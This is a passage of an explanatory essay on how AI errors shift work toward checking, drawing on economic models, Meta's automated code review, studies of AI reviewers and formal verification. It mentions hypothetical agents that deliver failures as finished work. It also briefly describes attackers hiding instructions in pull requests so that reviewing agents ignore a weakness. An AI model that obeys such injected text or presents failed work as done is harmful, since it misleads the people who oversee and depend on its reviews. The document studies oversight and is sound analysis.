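| 70% | Only the failures | 16.7 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | Everything | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If an expert has to check everything, a better agent saves her no time but costs more to rent. She would do better working alone than with an AI that solves 70% of problems.

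If each review took 0.1 of her day instead of 0.2, she could again oversee ten agents that solve half of all problems, and she would earn 3. With agents that solve 70%, each review would have to take only 0.06 of her day for her to do as well as she would by seeing only the failures. The more reliable the AI becomes, the quicker review has to be to match escalation.

She could also skip review and wait for escalations. Suppose the agents solve half of all problems but deliver one in five of their failures as finished work. Each agent now escalates 0.4 problems a day instead of 0.5, so she can oversee 12.5 agents instead of ten. She can oversee more only because some errors no longer reach her, and 1.25 wrong outputs leave the firm every day. If a wrong output produces nothing, as a failed problem does in the model, she still earns 3. If each one costs the firm as much as a solved problem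 brings in, and the agents' rent stays the same, she earns 1.75.

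## The view that fallible AI turns work into checking

AI systems make mistakes that look like correct answers. As AI takes over more tasks, people may therefore spend less time doing the work and more time checking it. How this changes a hierarchy depends on whether workers or experts do the checking.

Xu, Hou, Chen and Xie published an economic model of this view in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Like Bloom and colleagues, they model a two-layer firm, but they add an AI that gets a fixed share of its tasks wrong without any sign of error. They assume that the firm has a person check every AI output, because a single error could cost far more than the task is worth. Experts in Ide and Talamàs's model, by contrast, see only the failures.

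### Four ways to use fallible AI

A firm can let AI do a job by itself, which Xu and colleagues call automation, or have it help a person do the job, which they call augmentation. The firm can do either at the worker level or the expert level.

| Deployment | What the AI does | Who checks | Knowledge the firm requires of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-level automation | Completes the easiest tasks | Workers | Rises |
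| Worker-level augmentation | Helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge | Experts | Falls |
| Expert-level automation | Answers workers' questions in place of an expert | Experts | Falls |
| Expert-level augmentation | Helps experts answer questions faster | Experts, while preparing the answer | Falls |

In worker-level automation, an agent might fix simple software faults while a junior programmer checks each fix. The firm needs fewer programmers, so it can afford to hire programmers who know more and ask experts fewer questions.

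In worker-level augmentation, a junior programmer uses an assistant to write code she could not have written alone. She cannot tell whether the code is right, so an expert has to check it. The firm can hire people who know less because the assistant supplies some of the knowledge they lack.

In expert-level automation, workers ask the AI their questions and an expert reviews the resulting work. Each question requires a review and an occasional correction instead of a full consultation, so the firm benefits from hiring workers who ask more questions. A more capable AI does not change how much workers should know, because each review takes the same amount of time however many other questions the AI can answer.

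In expert-level augmentation, the AI might draft an expert's reply to a worker's question, and the expert writes her own if the draft is wrong. It then costs less to employ workers who ask many questions, as with the easier communication that Bloom and colleagues studied.

### When workers check the AI

The difficulty of problems in the model is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge x can solve every problem up to difficulty x, and experts can solve every problem. A worker costs w + kx²/2 a day, where w is the basic price of a day's work and k sets how much extra firms pay for knowledge. An expert costs w + k/2 a day. As before, each question takes a share c of an expert's day.

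With worker-level automation, the AI completes the easiest share r of tasks and gets a share h of them wrong. Doing a task by hand takes a worker one day, checking an AI output takes v days, and redoing a wrong one takes f days. If each solved problem is worth 1, then

profit per problem = 1 − (w + kx²/2) × [(1 − r) + (v + hf)r] − (w + k/2) × c(1 − x).

The square brackets contain the average worker time per problem, including tasks done by hand, checks and corrections. The last term is the cost of experts, who still only answer workers' questions.

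In one of the paper's examples, checking the AI's work on a task takes 0.4 days, and correcting a mistake takes another 0.8 days. If the AI gets 20% of its tasks wrong, checking and correction take an average of 0.56 days per task, compared with the full day a worker would need to do the task by hand. But when the AI does make a mistake, finding and correcting it takes 1.2 days, so the firm would have done better without AI on that task.

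The firm chooses the level of worker knowledge that maximizes profit. Before AI, this level is c(k + 2w)/(2k), or about 0.41. With AI, it is that figure divided by the worker time per problem, because the firm has fewer workers to pay higher wages for extra knowledge, while each question they avoid saves as much expert time as before. The level cannot be lower than r, because Xu and colleagues require workers to know enough to do any task they check.

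For a firm with 1,000 problems a day, the formula gives these results.

| Share of tasks AI completes | Worker knowledge | Workers | Experts | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 1,000 | 297 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 824 | 253 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 648 | 100 | 6.48 |

At 40%, the firm needs 44 fewer experts, but the span still narrows because the number of workers falls by 18% and the number of experts by only 15%. A narrower span therefore does not necessarily mean that senior people are overloaded. In this deployment they have less to do, because better-qualified workers do the checking and ask fewer questions.

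The span narrows and then widens as AI takes over more tasks. At first, automation reduces workers' tasks faster than better knowledge reduces their questions, so the firm cuts workers faster than experts. Later, the firm has to hire much more knowledgeable workers, and the need for experts falls faster. In this example, the span is narrowest when AI completes about 43% of tasks. The dip is very shallow, and by 55% the span is back where it started. At 90%, it reaches about 12.

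A more reliable AI raises the knowledge requirement further. If the AI gets 5% of its tasks wrong instead of 20%, workers spend less time on corrections, so the firm needs fewer workers. At 40% automation, it raises their knowledge from 0.49 to 0.52.

With very capable and reliable AI, the expert layer disappears. If a check takes a quarter of a day and the AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong, the firm hires only workers who can solve every problem once AI completes about 89% of tasks. The organization is also flat when an assistant answers novices' questions, but here it is flat because the firm no longer employs novices.

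### How much a checker needs to know

The model assumes that workers must know at least as much as the tasks they check require, and this assumption largely explains why the span widens so much. Without it, at 80% automation, the firm in the example would choose a knowledge level of 0.63 instead of 0.80, need 187 experts instead of 100, and have a span of 3.47 instead of 6.48.

The requirement is plausible for much professional work. A junior lawyer who does not know that a contract needs a certain clause is unlikely to notice that the AI left it out. But some work is easier to check than to do. A programmer may run a test that shows a program is wrong without knowing how to fix it. She could pass the failed task to an expert, so the firm could hire less knowledgeable checkers but would need more experts. Xu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold best in fields such as software,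 law and financial analysis, where outputs are usually right or wrong and errors have serious consequences, and less well in creative work, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

Knowing the work may also not be enough. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Alex Moehring and collaborators' study of hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated them as independent evidence even though both were often based on the same information. The study shows that qualified people can fail to combine their own knowledge with an AI's output. It does not measure how many errors a checker would miss, because the radiologists used the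 AI as an adviser and did not review its finished work.

### When experts check the AI

In the other three deployments, experts do the checking, which saves time only if it is quicker than answering the question directly. With the numbers used so far, both take 0.5 days. An expert would spend 0.4 days reviewing a piece of AI-assisted work and, on average, another 0.1 days helping to correct it. The firm would therefore gain nothing from worker-level augmentation.

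Xu and colleagues also give an example with quicker reviews (k = 0.7, w = 0.3, c = 0.7 and v = 0.2). If the AI is again wrong 20% of the time, reviewing and correcting a piece of work takes 0.34 days of expert time, about half as long as answering a question. The table below shows worker-level augmentation for a firm with 1,000 workers and 1,000 problems a day. Its first column gives the share of problems beyond the workers' own knowledge that they can attempt with AI.

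| Share AI helps with | Worker knowledge | Questions to experts | Reviews by experts | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 350 | 0 | 245 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 290 | 193 | 269 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 123 | 494 | 254 |

At 80%, workers ask about a third as many questions as before, but the firm needs slightly more experts. A firm that counted only escalations would conclude that its experts had much less to do. Because the number of workers stays the same in this deployment, a narrower span means the firm needs more expert time.

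The extra work for experts comes from the firm's hiring decisions. If the firm kept workers with a knowledge level of 0.65, AI help with 40% of the harder problems would reduce the number of experts it needs from 245 to 195. The firm instead hires less knowledgeable workers because it saves more in wages than it spends on additional experts. This result depends on workers using AI unsupervised for tasks they understand and sending experts only the rest. If workers also sent experts AI work they could have checked themselves, experts would have more work even if hiring didn't change.

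Expert-level automation increases the load on experts even more. With the same numbers, it becomes worthwhile once the AI can answer questions up to a difficulty of about 0.48. At that point, the firm lowers worker knowledge from 0.65 to 0.32, and the number of experts it needs rises from 245 to about 419. The AI answers some questions, but experts have to review the work that follows and still answer all the harder questions. Even when the AI can answer questions up to a difficulty of 0.8, the firm still needs 305 experts.

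With expert-level augmentation, the outcome depends on how much faster the AI makes each consultation. Suppose the AI cuts the time per answer by 40%, but correcting its errors takes up half the time saved. The firm then hires workers with a knowledge level of 0.52, who ask 480 questions instead of 350, and it needs 269 experts. If the AI cuts the time by 80% and makes just as many errors, workers ask 740 questions, but the firm needs only 207 experts.

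In this model, checking therefore adds to senior people's workload only when workers cannot judge the AI's work and the AI is not yet good enough to save experts more time than the less knowledgeable workers take up. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that flatten their hierarchies early, expecting later savings, could create bottlenecks in quality control and exception handling.

### How long a check takes

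The value of AI in the model depends heavily on how long a check takes compared with doing the task. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares these times using data from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI models on realistic professional tasks. It reports that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a finished version. A check therefore took 27% as long as doing the task, compared with 40% in the first example above.

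GPT-5, the model in this calculation, took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, 90 times faster than an expert. But an expert who reviewed every draft would gain much less speed. Graders preferred the AI's draft to an expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redid the other 61% from scratch, she would spend about 360 minutes per task including the review, making her only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the rejected drafts needed almost no correction, she could be up to 3.56 times as fast.

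A newer model would produce more acceptable drafts, which would raise the lower figure. But even an AI that produced perfect work instantly could make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes on each review. This limit assumes that reviewing at work takes as long as grading did in the evaluation. Review might be quicker for a colleague who knows the client and the project, or slower for one who has to trace every figure to its source.

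### If firms do not check everything

Xu and colleagues assume that firms check every output, that checkers find every error, and that the amount of work stays fixed. Their model can therefore be used to estimate what full checking would cost, but not to predict whether firms will do it. *GDPval*'s calculations also assume perfect review, as *Counting the Bandages* points out.

The assumption of perfect checking makes very unreliable AI look useful. In the first example, where AI completes 40% of tasks, the firm would profit from an AI that is wrong up to 75% of the time, because checkers catch every mistake and redo the work. If AI completes 80% of tasks, the limit falls to about 56%, because the firm has to pay for more knowledgeable checkers. If checkers missed a modest share of such frequent errors, many wrong outputs would leave the firm.

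Firms may also find it cheaper to skip the checks. In the 40% example, checking and correcting an AI task costs the firm about 0.19 in wages. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, skipping this step saves money only if an error costs less than about the value of one solved problem. That limit rises to seven times the value of a solved problem if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and to about 70 times if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. So as AI improves, only firms with very costly errors have a financial reason to check everything.

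Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking AI work will become a problem for the whole economy. More computing power makes it cheaper to have AI do a task, but verifying the result still takes scarce human time. They expect a growing amount of work to be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still profit from using AI for such work if other people bear much of the harm from the AI's errors, and the firm can report higher output while hidden faults accumulate. The argument is theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on verification remaining expensive. Better tests or clearer records of what an agent did could reduce the human time needed. Catalini and colleagues recommend that companies invest in verification as a central part of production.

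The load on experts also depends on the assumption that output is fixed. With output fixed, the firm in the first example employs 176 fewer workers when it automates 40% of its tasks. If it instead kept all 1,000 workers and took on more problems, it could handle 1,214 a day but would need 308 experts instead of 297. If it did not hire the additional 11, its existing experts would be overloaded, and the narrower span would in that case indicate a shortage of expert time.

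People may also take on more work than they can check properly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. When AI improves, she takes on more projects and puts less effort into each. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, total successful work rises.

If she overestimates the AI, a better system can reduce the number of projects that succeed. Suppose she spends an hour on each of eight projects and 90% succeed, for an average of 7.2 successes. After an upgrade, she thinks half an hour is enough and takes on 16 projects. If only 40% of them succeed, the average falls to 6.4. If she underestimates the AI, upgrades still help, but less than they could. Qi and Wang suggest giving workers a more accurate picture of what the AI can do, or charging them part of the cost of using it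 so that they take on fewer projects. Their results are mathematical and do not show how often workers misjudge AI in this way.

### Why rarer errors make vigilance more expensive

A firm can tell its staff to check every AI output, but it often cannot see how carefully they do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people who check a reliable AI spend effort on outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply as errors become rarer.

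Suppose a careful check finds every error, but the checker would have to be paid at least $5 to make the effort worthwhile. The firm cannot observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final output is correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of getting the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $500, and she will collect it for almost every output.

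Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm $1,000. With the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a careful check prevents an average loss of $10 and takes $5 worth of effort. The check is worth doing, but the firm will not pay a $500 bonus for it. It will accept the average loss of $10, and one output in 100 will contain an error. With the less reliable AI, the firm would pay the $50 bonus to prevent an average loss of $100, and no errors would get through.

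Improving the AI can even leave the firm worse off. If the AI is wrong 7% of the time, the firm loses about $70 per output without checks, and the bonus needed to motivate careful checks is slightly more than that. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the firm can get careful checks for a bonus of only $50. Because this example ignores the time needed to correct errors, it makes the less reliable AI look better than it is. But it shows why, according to Wharton, a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI, delay adopting a better one, or rely on AI alone and accept its occasional failures.

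*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of the result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes may slow this growth, but if payment depends only on whether outputs are correct, it still rises without limit as p approaches zero. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a related conclusion. In its model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier to produce, so firms have to pay more to motivate people to do better.

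These proofs assume that checkers care only about pay and effort. Many people also care about their professional reputation or about the customers an error would hurt. The online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied relied on such norms to keep its code reviewers thorough. According to Wharton's summary, norms alone will not keep checkers attentive when AI rarely fails. The proofs cannot test this prediction because they leave norms out.

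Firms can also reward employees for finding errors instead of for correct outputs. In the example, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a $500 bonus for each error found would cost the firm only $5 per output on average. But the firm would have to confirm that each reported error was real, and some employees might dislike pay that depends on rare events.

Another option is to make the AI's failures more predictable. Bastani and Cachon find that firms benefit when AI is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. In a discussion that Wharton summarizes, Cachon says that knowing when to let AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its output. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to the AI and spend her time on the others.

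Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The firm gives checkers some tasks in which it knows the AI's answer is wrong and pays a bonus for each one they correct. If it plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $100 for each correction, a careful check earns the checker $5 on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The firm can alter correct AI outputs or reuse mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easier to produce in large numbers, but they have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, because checkers who learn to recognize planted errors can collect the bonus without checking anything else.

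## The view that machines should check machines

Careful human checking is slow, and firms find it hard to pay for when errors are rare. Some researchers therefore want AI to check AI work, with people stepping in only when the stakes are high or the AI's confidence is low. AI agents would then handle both the routine work and its review, and experts would again see mainly exceptions.

### Why human review may not keep up

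Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues for this view in a short essay. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker," because he thinks review works only when author and reviewer work at similar speeds. A competent developer writes a few hundred lines of careful code a day, so a colleague can keep up. A language model writes as much in seconds. If people have to check everything it produces, he expects them to skim and eventually to approve work without reading it.

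Suppose a team can review 20 changes a day. If AI raises submissions from 20 to 30 a day, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. The team can then hire reviewers, accept fewer changes or spend a third less time on each one. The last option has no immediate downside and is hard for anyone outside the team to notice.

*The End of Code Review*, a longer paper by Monperrus, applies the argument to software. Monperrus argues that agents can serve each established purpose of review more cheaply. An agent looking for defects can read the whole file, its history and its tests, whereas a person usually reads only the changed lines. Agents can also enforce a team's style rules and search systematically for known kinds of security flaw. Reviews also spread knowledge within a team, and he proposes that agents do this instead by writing explanations and updating the documentation.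 Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. For most other changes, one AI agent would review another's work. People would read a summary and step in when the agents reported uncertainty.

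Monperrus's argument about speed is stronger than his evidence that agents review well. He cites high scores on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults that users have already reported, but a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported. He also cites research at Microsoft that found human reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors. If so, a company loses less by dropping human review, but agents may miss the same errors. Monperrus calls for a controlled comparison of human and AI reviewers and concedes that, without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with mentoring and pair programming, which would use some of the time that agents had saved senior developers.

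### Who answers for the code

In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes the same mismatch in speed. When he wrote it, the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. He agrees that machines should review machine-written code before any person does. But he believes machines cannot be held accountable, so people still need to understand what the machines produce.

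Ronacher also points out that a project can limit incoming contributions. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This wastes some of the AI's speed, but it leaves reviewers with an amount of work they can handle. Monperrus rules this option out by assuming that companies want everything AI can write.

Monperrus responds to the concern about accountability by arguing that companies already let automated tests block or release software without a named person answering for each decision. The disagreement is about whether someone can answer for a system without understanding the individual changes that pass through it. Ronacher compares this to the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. He thinks responsibility for software might shift in the same way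 but does not yet see how. Replacing faulty software is also a poor remedy once it has exposed someone's medical records.

Practitioners have not settled the question either. Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev published the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored it. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, about 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. The requester may be a novice who could not have judged the code.

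### How Meta decides which changes need a person

Meta uses a limited form of machine review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that human-submitted changes became about twice as long. If other changes lengthened as much, each developer now accounts for roughly three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

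Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review); a "diff" is Meta's term for a proposed change. RADAR first sorts changes by source, because each source has its own entry conditions. Risk thresholds vary between Meta's organizations.

| Source of the change | Main conditions for entry | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | People have approved the script | None |
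| Script that uses a language model | People have approved its configuration | Safest 20% of changes |
| AI agent following standard instructions for one type of job | 60 days without a production incident, few reversals or human rejections, and a daily limit | Safest 20%, or 50% for instructions with a strong record |
| Person | Suitable role and experience, and a team on call for the code | Safest 5% |

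Changes from approved fixed scripts skip the remaining checks on individual changes. RADAR next applies fixed rules to all other changes. These rules exclude, for example, open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law.

A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious failure in a live service. It ranks changes by risk, and only those below the threshold continue. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes would catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

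A language model reads the remaining changes. It can accept a change only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and every part of the change belongs to a category Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests. A change with any sign of a logic error, a security weakness or major restructuring goes to a human reviewer.

A bot's change that passes every check goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A person whose change passes can publish it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, it doesn't need the later review.

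RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, at up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues do not report what share of all Meta's changes this is. The median time in review was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submission to closing. A duration cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three times as long.

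Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. These ratios overstate the case for automated review, because RADAR is designed to select safe changes. If the safest half of all changes caused 2% of incidents and the other half caused 98%, the safest half would have one forty-ninth of the other half's incident rate even with the same people reviewing everything. To measure the effect of the reviewer, Meta would have to randomly assign changes of similar risk to people and machines.

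One footnote is more informative about what Meta gave up. Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Meta also loosened a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after. The results are good evidence that a company with strong testing can stop having people read many of its low-risk changes, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could replace people on the changes that RADAR still sends to them.

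### Faster decisions, but not better reviews

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares open-source projects before and after they adopted AI reviewers, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026. The paper distinguishes early AI reviewers, which mainly comment on the changed code, from agents that can also explore the rest of the project and run tools.

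They measured speed as the number of days to a decision per thousand lines of changed code. They measured quality by counting pull requests with at least one warning sign, such as a delay of more than two days, over 500 changed lines or a missing explanation.

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change after agents arrived | Change in share with a warning sign |
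|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 points, not significant |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Rapidly, starting with early AI reviewers | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1, not significant | +4.4 points |

Reviews became faster in the first two groups, but quality did not improve in any group. Some of the gain in speed may come from how speed was measured. Agents often took part in reviews of larger changes, and a three-day review counts as faster for a large change than for a small one.

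The quality result is also limited because Zhong and colleagues counted warning signs, not defects. The sign that rose most, reliance on one reviewer for at least half of an author's pull requests, appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those with agents. A project that uses the same AI reviewer for everything will trigger this warning almost automatically. Whether this reliance does harm depends on whether the reviewer keeps missing the same kinds of error.

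In the fastest patterns after agents arrived, the agent typically posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. This is close to the token approval that Monperrus predicts.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. It found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from agents. Agents made many more suggestions, so developers used about 14,500 from each group. But developers also had to sort through about 73,000 agent suggestions that they didn't use, compared with about 11,000 from people.

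An unused suggestion can still be useful. In a sample of 383 unused agent suggestions, 29% were wrong, but in another 24% developers solved the problem differently. Developers adopted about 5,500 suggestions from agents for fixing defects, compared with about 330 from people. This gap probably exaggerates the agents' advantage, because the comparison counts only suggestions that include code, and a person can describe a defect without attaching new code.

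The agents served some purposes of review better than others. More than 95% of their comments were about improving the code or finding defects. People reviewing human-written code asked about the author's intentions or reasoning in 31% of their comments. The conversations date from 2022 to November 2025, so current agents may give better advice and ask more useful questions.

Only 928 of the conversations involved agents reviewing agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work, so the study provides very little evidence about the independent AI reviewers that Monperrus recommends. Other projects already use automated review much more heavily. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 7,625, or 59%, and people alone reviewed 1,316. People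 may have looked at more of these pull requests without leaving a comment.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so automated review usually supplements human review rather than replacing it. The human review may be shallow, since about 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach production, which is necessary to find out whether either kind of review works.

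### Why a second checker may add little

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error, and each of two AI reviewers catches 80% of errors when working alone. The first reviewer misses 20. The number that get past both is

100 × 0.2 × the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses.

| How the second reviewer's misses relate to the first's | Errors that get past both |
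|---|---|
| They are independent, so it misses 20% of the remaining errors | 4 |
| It misses half of the remaining errors | 10 |
| It misses exactly the same errors | 20 |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be just as useful if it is different enough. A reviewer that catches half of all errors, independently of the first reviewer, also leaves ten errors. Adding a third or fourth copy with identical blind spots would still leave 20, even if their unanimous approval looked reassuring.

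The same reasoning applies to an agent that reviews its own work. It may already have tested its code and corrected the errors it could recognize, so the remaining errors are the ones it is worst at finding. A fresh copy that runs new tests may still find some of them. Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots, and recommends having several different models review a change and approving it only when all agree.

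That safeguard takes up human time. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the 900 sound changes, a single reviewer sends 90 of them to people. Two independent reviewers send 171, because an objection from either one is enough. Reviewers that differ catch more of each other's misses but also raise more false alarms.

An attacker can hide instructions in a pull request that tell a reviewing agent to ignore a weakness, and the same text may work on several agents at once, making them fail together. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

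The calculation also assumes that AI reviewers can usually tell good work from bad, which is probably harder where no test gives a clear answer. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It judges the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These tests measure how well models do the work, not how well they review it. But a model that cannot write a good enough research plan may also approve an inadequate one, whereas with code a failed test can reveal the mistake.

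Human reviewers can also take on an agent's blind spots. A reviewer who starts with the agent's summary may check only what it mentions, and then she is likely to miss whatever the agent missed. To get the most from human review, a company could ask her to form her own view before she sees the agent's.

### Proofs that nobody needs to read

Formal verification avoids shared blind spots in a different way. Someone first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do or must never do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic.

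In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing machine-checked proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any false step, however plausible it looks, and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

Formal verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a partner company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to try to make it crash but cannot rule out a crash on inputs that were not tested. These tests were automatically converted into specifications, and Claude wrote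 proofs that covered all inputs up to a fixed size.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A person reading one line per second would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read them all, but nobody has to because the proof checker checks them. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a program's memory.

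Claude's proofs are precise but limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points where the tests enter the libraries. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a particular processor type and operating system. Within those limits, the test programs finish without crashing or making a memory error. They could still return the wrong answer, just as a calculator that always shows zero would be wrong without crashing.

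People therefore still have to check that the specification matches what they want, that the model of the computer is accurate enough, and that the proved cases cover how people will use the software. For crashes, this is fairly easy, because almost nobody wants a program to crash and developers had already written the tests. In some other cases, a published standard can serve as the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, follows the format's official description.

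Most business software has no such standard. Suppose a payroll specification requires the program to pay each employee her hourly rate multiplied by her hours. An agent can write a program and prove that it meets this specification, but if the company owes a higher rate for overtime, the program will underpay everyone who works overtime. Only someone who knows the pay rules is likely to notice the omission. She has much less to read than if she reviewed the whole program, and she does not have to check the specification again each time an agent rewrites the code. But if the agent also writes the specification, its misunderstanding of the pay rules can end up in both the specification and the program, and the proof checker will accept the result.

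## Does AI add to the amount of checking?

Most software companies still have people check AI-written code before merging it, and the views above differ on what this does to experts' workload. Experts should have less to do if AI mainly answers novices' questions, but they may have more to do if it mainly produces work that looks finished but may be wrong, because somebody has to read that work. Two large studies of software development measured what happened after programmers got AI tools. One covers firms and includes review time, while the other covers individual programmers and how much of their extra code ends up in released software.

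### Longer reviews at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are working on. Jellyfish combines staff records, code repositories, calendars, records of AI use, and issue trackers, which list the faults a team has to fix and the features it has to build. The November 2026 version covers 445 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

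Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at a firm that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that had not. For example, if pull requests rose by 50% at adopters and by 15% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 35 percentage points. The method removes the effect of anything that affects all firms alike, but not of factors that affect both when a firm adopts AI and how fast it grows. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing had little to do with growth, because firms take very different amounts of time over security checks, legal approval and pilot projects. This is plausible, although a firm that expects a busy year might hurry these steps.

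In an earlier write-up, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the date it began using a business licence for either of the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The estimates therefore average over engineers who use AI heavily and colleagues who don't use it. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the November results for firms that adopted coding agents.

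| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Waiting time for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

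Engineers submitted over a third more changes, but their firms finished only about 14% more of the tasks on their lists. The backlog of open pull requests also grew more than any single measure in the table. If engineers submit ten pull requests a day and each takes two days to get approval, about 20 are open at any time. With 35.7% more pull requests, each taking 56.1% longer, about 42 are open.

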